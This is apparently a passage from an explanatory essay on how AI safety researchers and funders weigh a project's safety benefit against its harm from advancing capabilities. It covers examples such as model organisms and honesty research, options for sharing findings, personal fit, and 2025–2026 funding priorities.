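Suppose half the projects in Q have a benefit of 22 and a harm of 8, and the other half have a benefit of 18 and a harm of 22. The averages are still 20 and 15. With the 2 units of learning included, a project of the first kind is worth 16 units and a project of the second kind is worth −2. The gap between them is 18 units, six times the gap between P and Q.

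Critch thought agent foundations was an area like this, and recommended applying it where it would help to represent the moral values of a whole society in AI. Critch's reading list includes one of Critch's own papers, about games in which the players can read each other's source code. A student could apply that theory to accountability by asking what an AI company would have to reveal for outsiders to trust its promises. The student could also use it to make a fleet of trading programs coordinate better, with much less obvious benefit to others.

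Guest and colleagues give examples of projects that may reduce large risks more than they make AI useful. One is building "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous fault in order to study it. Another is honesty research, although some versions of it would also help chatbots answer everyday questions accurately. Guest and colleagues advise funders not to support only these subjects, because experts disagree about which subjects have the best ratio of benefit to harm. Some of the paper's reviewers disputed the examples.

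### Choosing whom to tell

The researcher can also change B and C after finishing the work by deciding who gets the results. The figures below are for one hypothetical finding and leave out learning.

| What the researcher does | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Publishes after companies have added safeguards | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Tells a few safety teams | 10 | 2 | 8 |
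| Tells nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Telling a few teams gives up half the benefit but is still the best option if they keep the secret. If a leak would bring the full harm of 15 and no extra benefit, limited sharing is better than delayed publication only when the chance of a leak is below about 8%, and better than immediate publication when that chance is below about 23%.

Guest and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes could pass such findings to the people who need them. They reported in 2023 that Britain's institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had expressed some intention to help. But they think limited sharing will often be inappropriate, partly because it stops other scientists from building on the work.

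Secrecy also has a political drawback. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, Krueger accepted that MIRI had a reasonable case for keeping research secret, because its ideas lay outside the mainstream. But he thought MIRI might still benefit from publishing some unusual ideas that could advance capabilities. It had little name recognition among machine-learning researchers, and a successful paper might have led them to take MIRI's warnings seriously. He considered their attitude critical for getting good policies on existential risk, though someone at MIRI disagreed.

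### Personal fit

People differ in how much they can do in each area, and this can outweigh the difference in value between the areas. If a researcher would be twice as productive in P as the estimates assume, P is worth 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, the same as Q. Fit can also depend on whom the researcher knows. Someone who has worked for a regulator may be able to get an auditing tool adopted when it would otherwise only be published, which raises B.

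Talent also increases the harm a project does. If Q's true harm is 22, its results do 2 units of net damage, and a researcher who is twice as productive does 4. Good fit is therefore a strong reason to choose one probably beneficial project over another, but it does little to justify joining a project when it is unclear whether the net effect is good or bad.

### Guidelines for researchers

When Krueger made his proposal, around the time of the debate over releasing OpenAI's GPT-2, he saw some consensus that safety researchers needn't worry much about advancing capabilities. The best argument for this was that somebody else would probably do the same work within six months. Krueger mostly agreed, but knew of no thorough attempt to test it. He suspected people might believe it because they wanted to continue their research and saw nobody else worrying.

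He proposed that one to four people spend up to two years on the question, if it proved tractable. They would write practical guidelines on when researchers should be concerned about advancing capabilities, how to judge how serious the concern is, and when to stop a project or change how they publish it because of that concern.

Later work provides parts of such guidelines, including Hendrycks and Mazeika's capabilities test and X-Risk Sheet. Guest and colleagues advise funders to ask how much a project would reduce the risks of accidents and misuse, how much it would increase them, and whether anyone could prevent the increase. None of these sets a threshold at which a researcher should stop. Conjecture's demand for an "overwhelming" case comes closer, but it doesn't specify how large a benefit would be overwhelming.

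A fixed limit may be impossible because the harm depends on what other groups are about to do. Before starting, researchers could still write down what result would make them stop or restrict publication. A team working on Q might agree to consult outside reviewers if its method improves general test scores more than safety scores. Committing to this in advance would make it harder for the team to explain the harm away after a year's work.

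### How institutions chose priorities in 2025 and 2026

Funders and institutes have mostly set priorities by topic. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, sorted safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. Coefficient Giving offered about $40 million that year for work in 21 technical areas. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and invited proposals from fields as different as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. Spreading money this widely is close to holding a portfolio, which suits a subject in which nobody knows which approach will work.

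Harm gets less attention than benefit in the priority-setting exercises that report their criteria. The 2025 expert survey had no question about harm, and the Future of Life Institute's test for doctoral fellowships concerns benefit (B). The Singapore organisers looked for broad agreement, which is a sensible way to write a consensus, but research is most likely to divide participants when people dispute whether it lowers or raises risk.

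Guest and colleagues warn that when a programme offers a lot of money under a loose definition of safety, researchers who mainly want to advance capabilities may describe their work as alignment to get funding. They recommend that applicants explain in detail why their project reduces risk in particular, and that critics then look for faults in the explanation.

A funder could ask for a low and a high estimate of harm on the application form. If applicants gave only the net benefit, Q at 5 would look better than P at 3. An application for Q that gave "benefit 20, harm 12 to 20" would show reviewers that the harm estimate is uncertain and needs checking.
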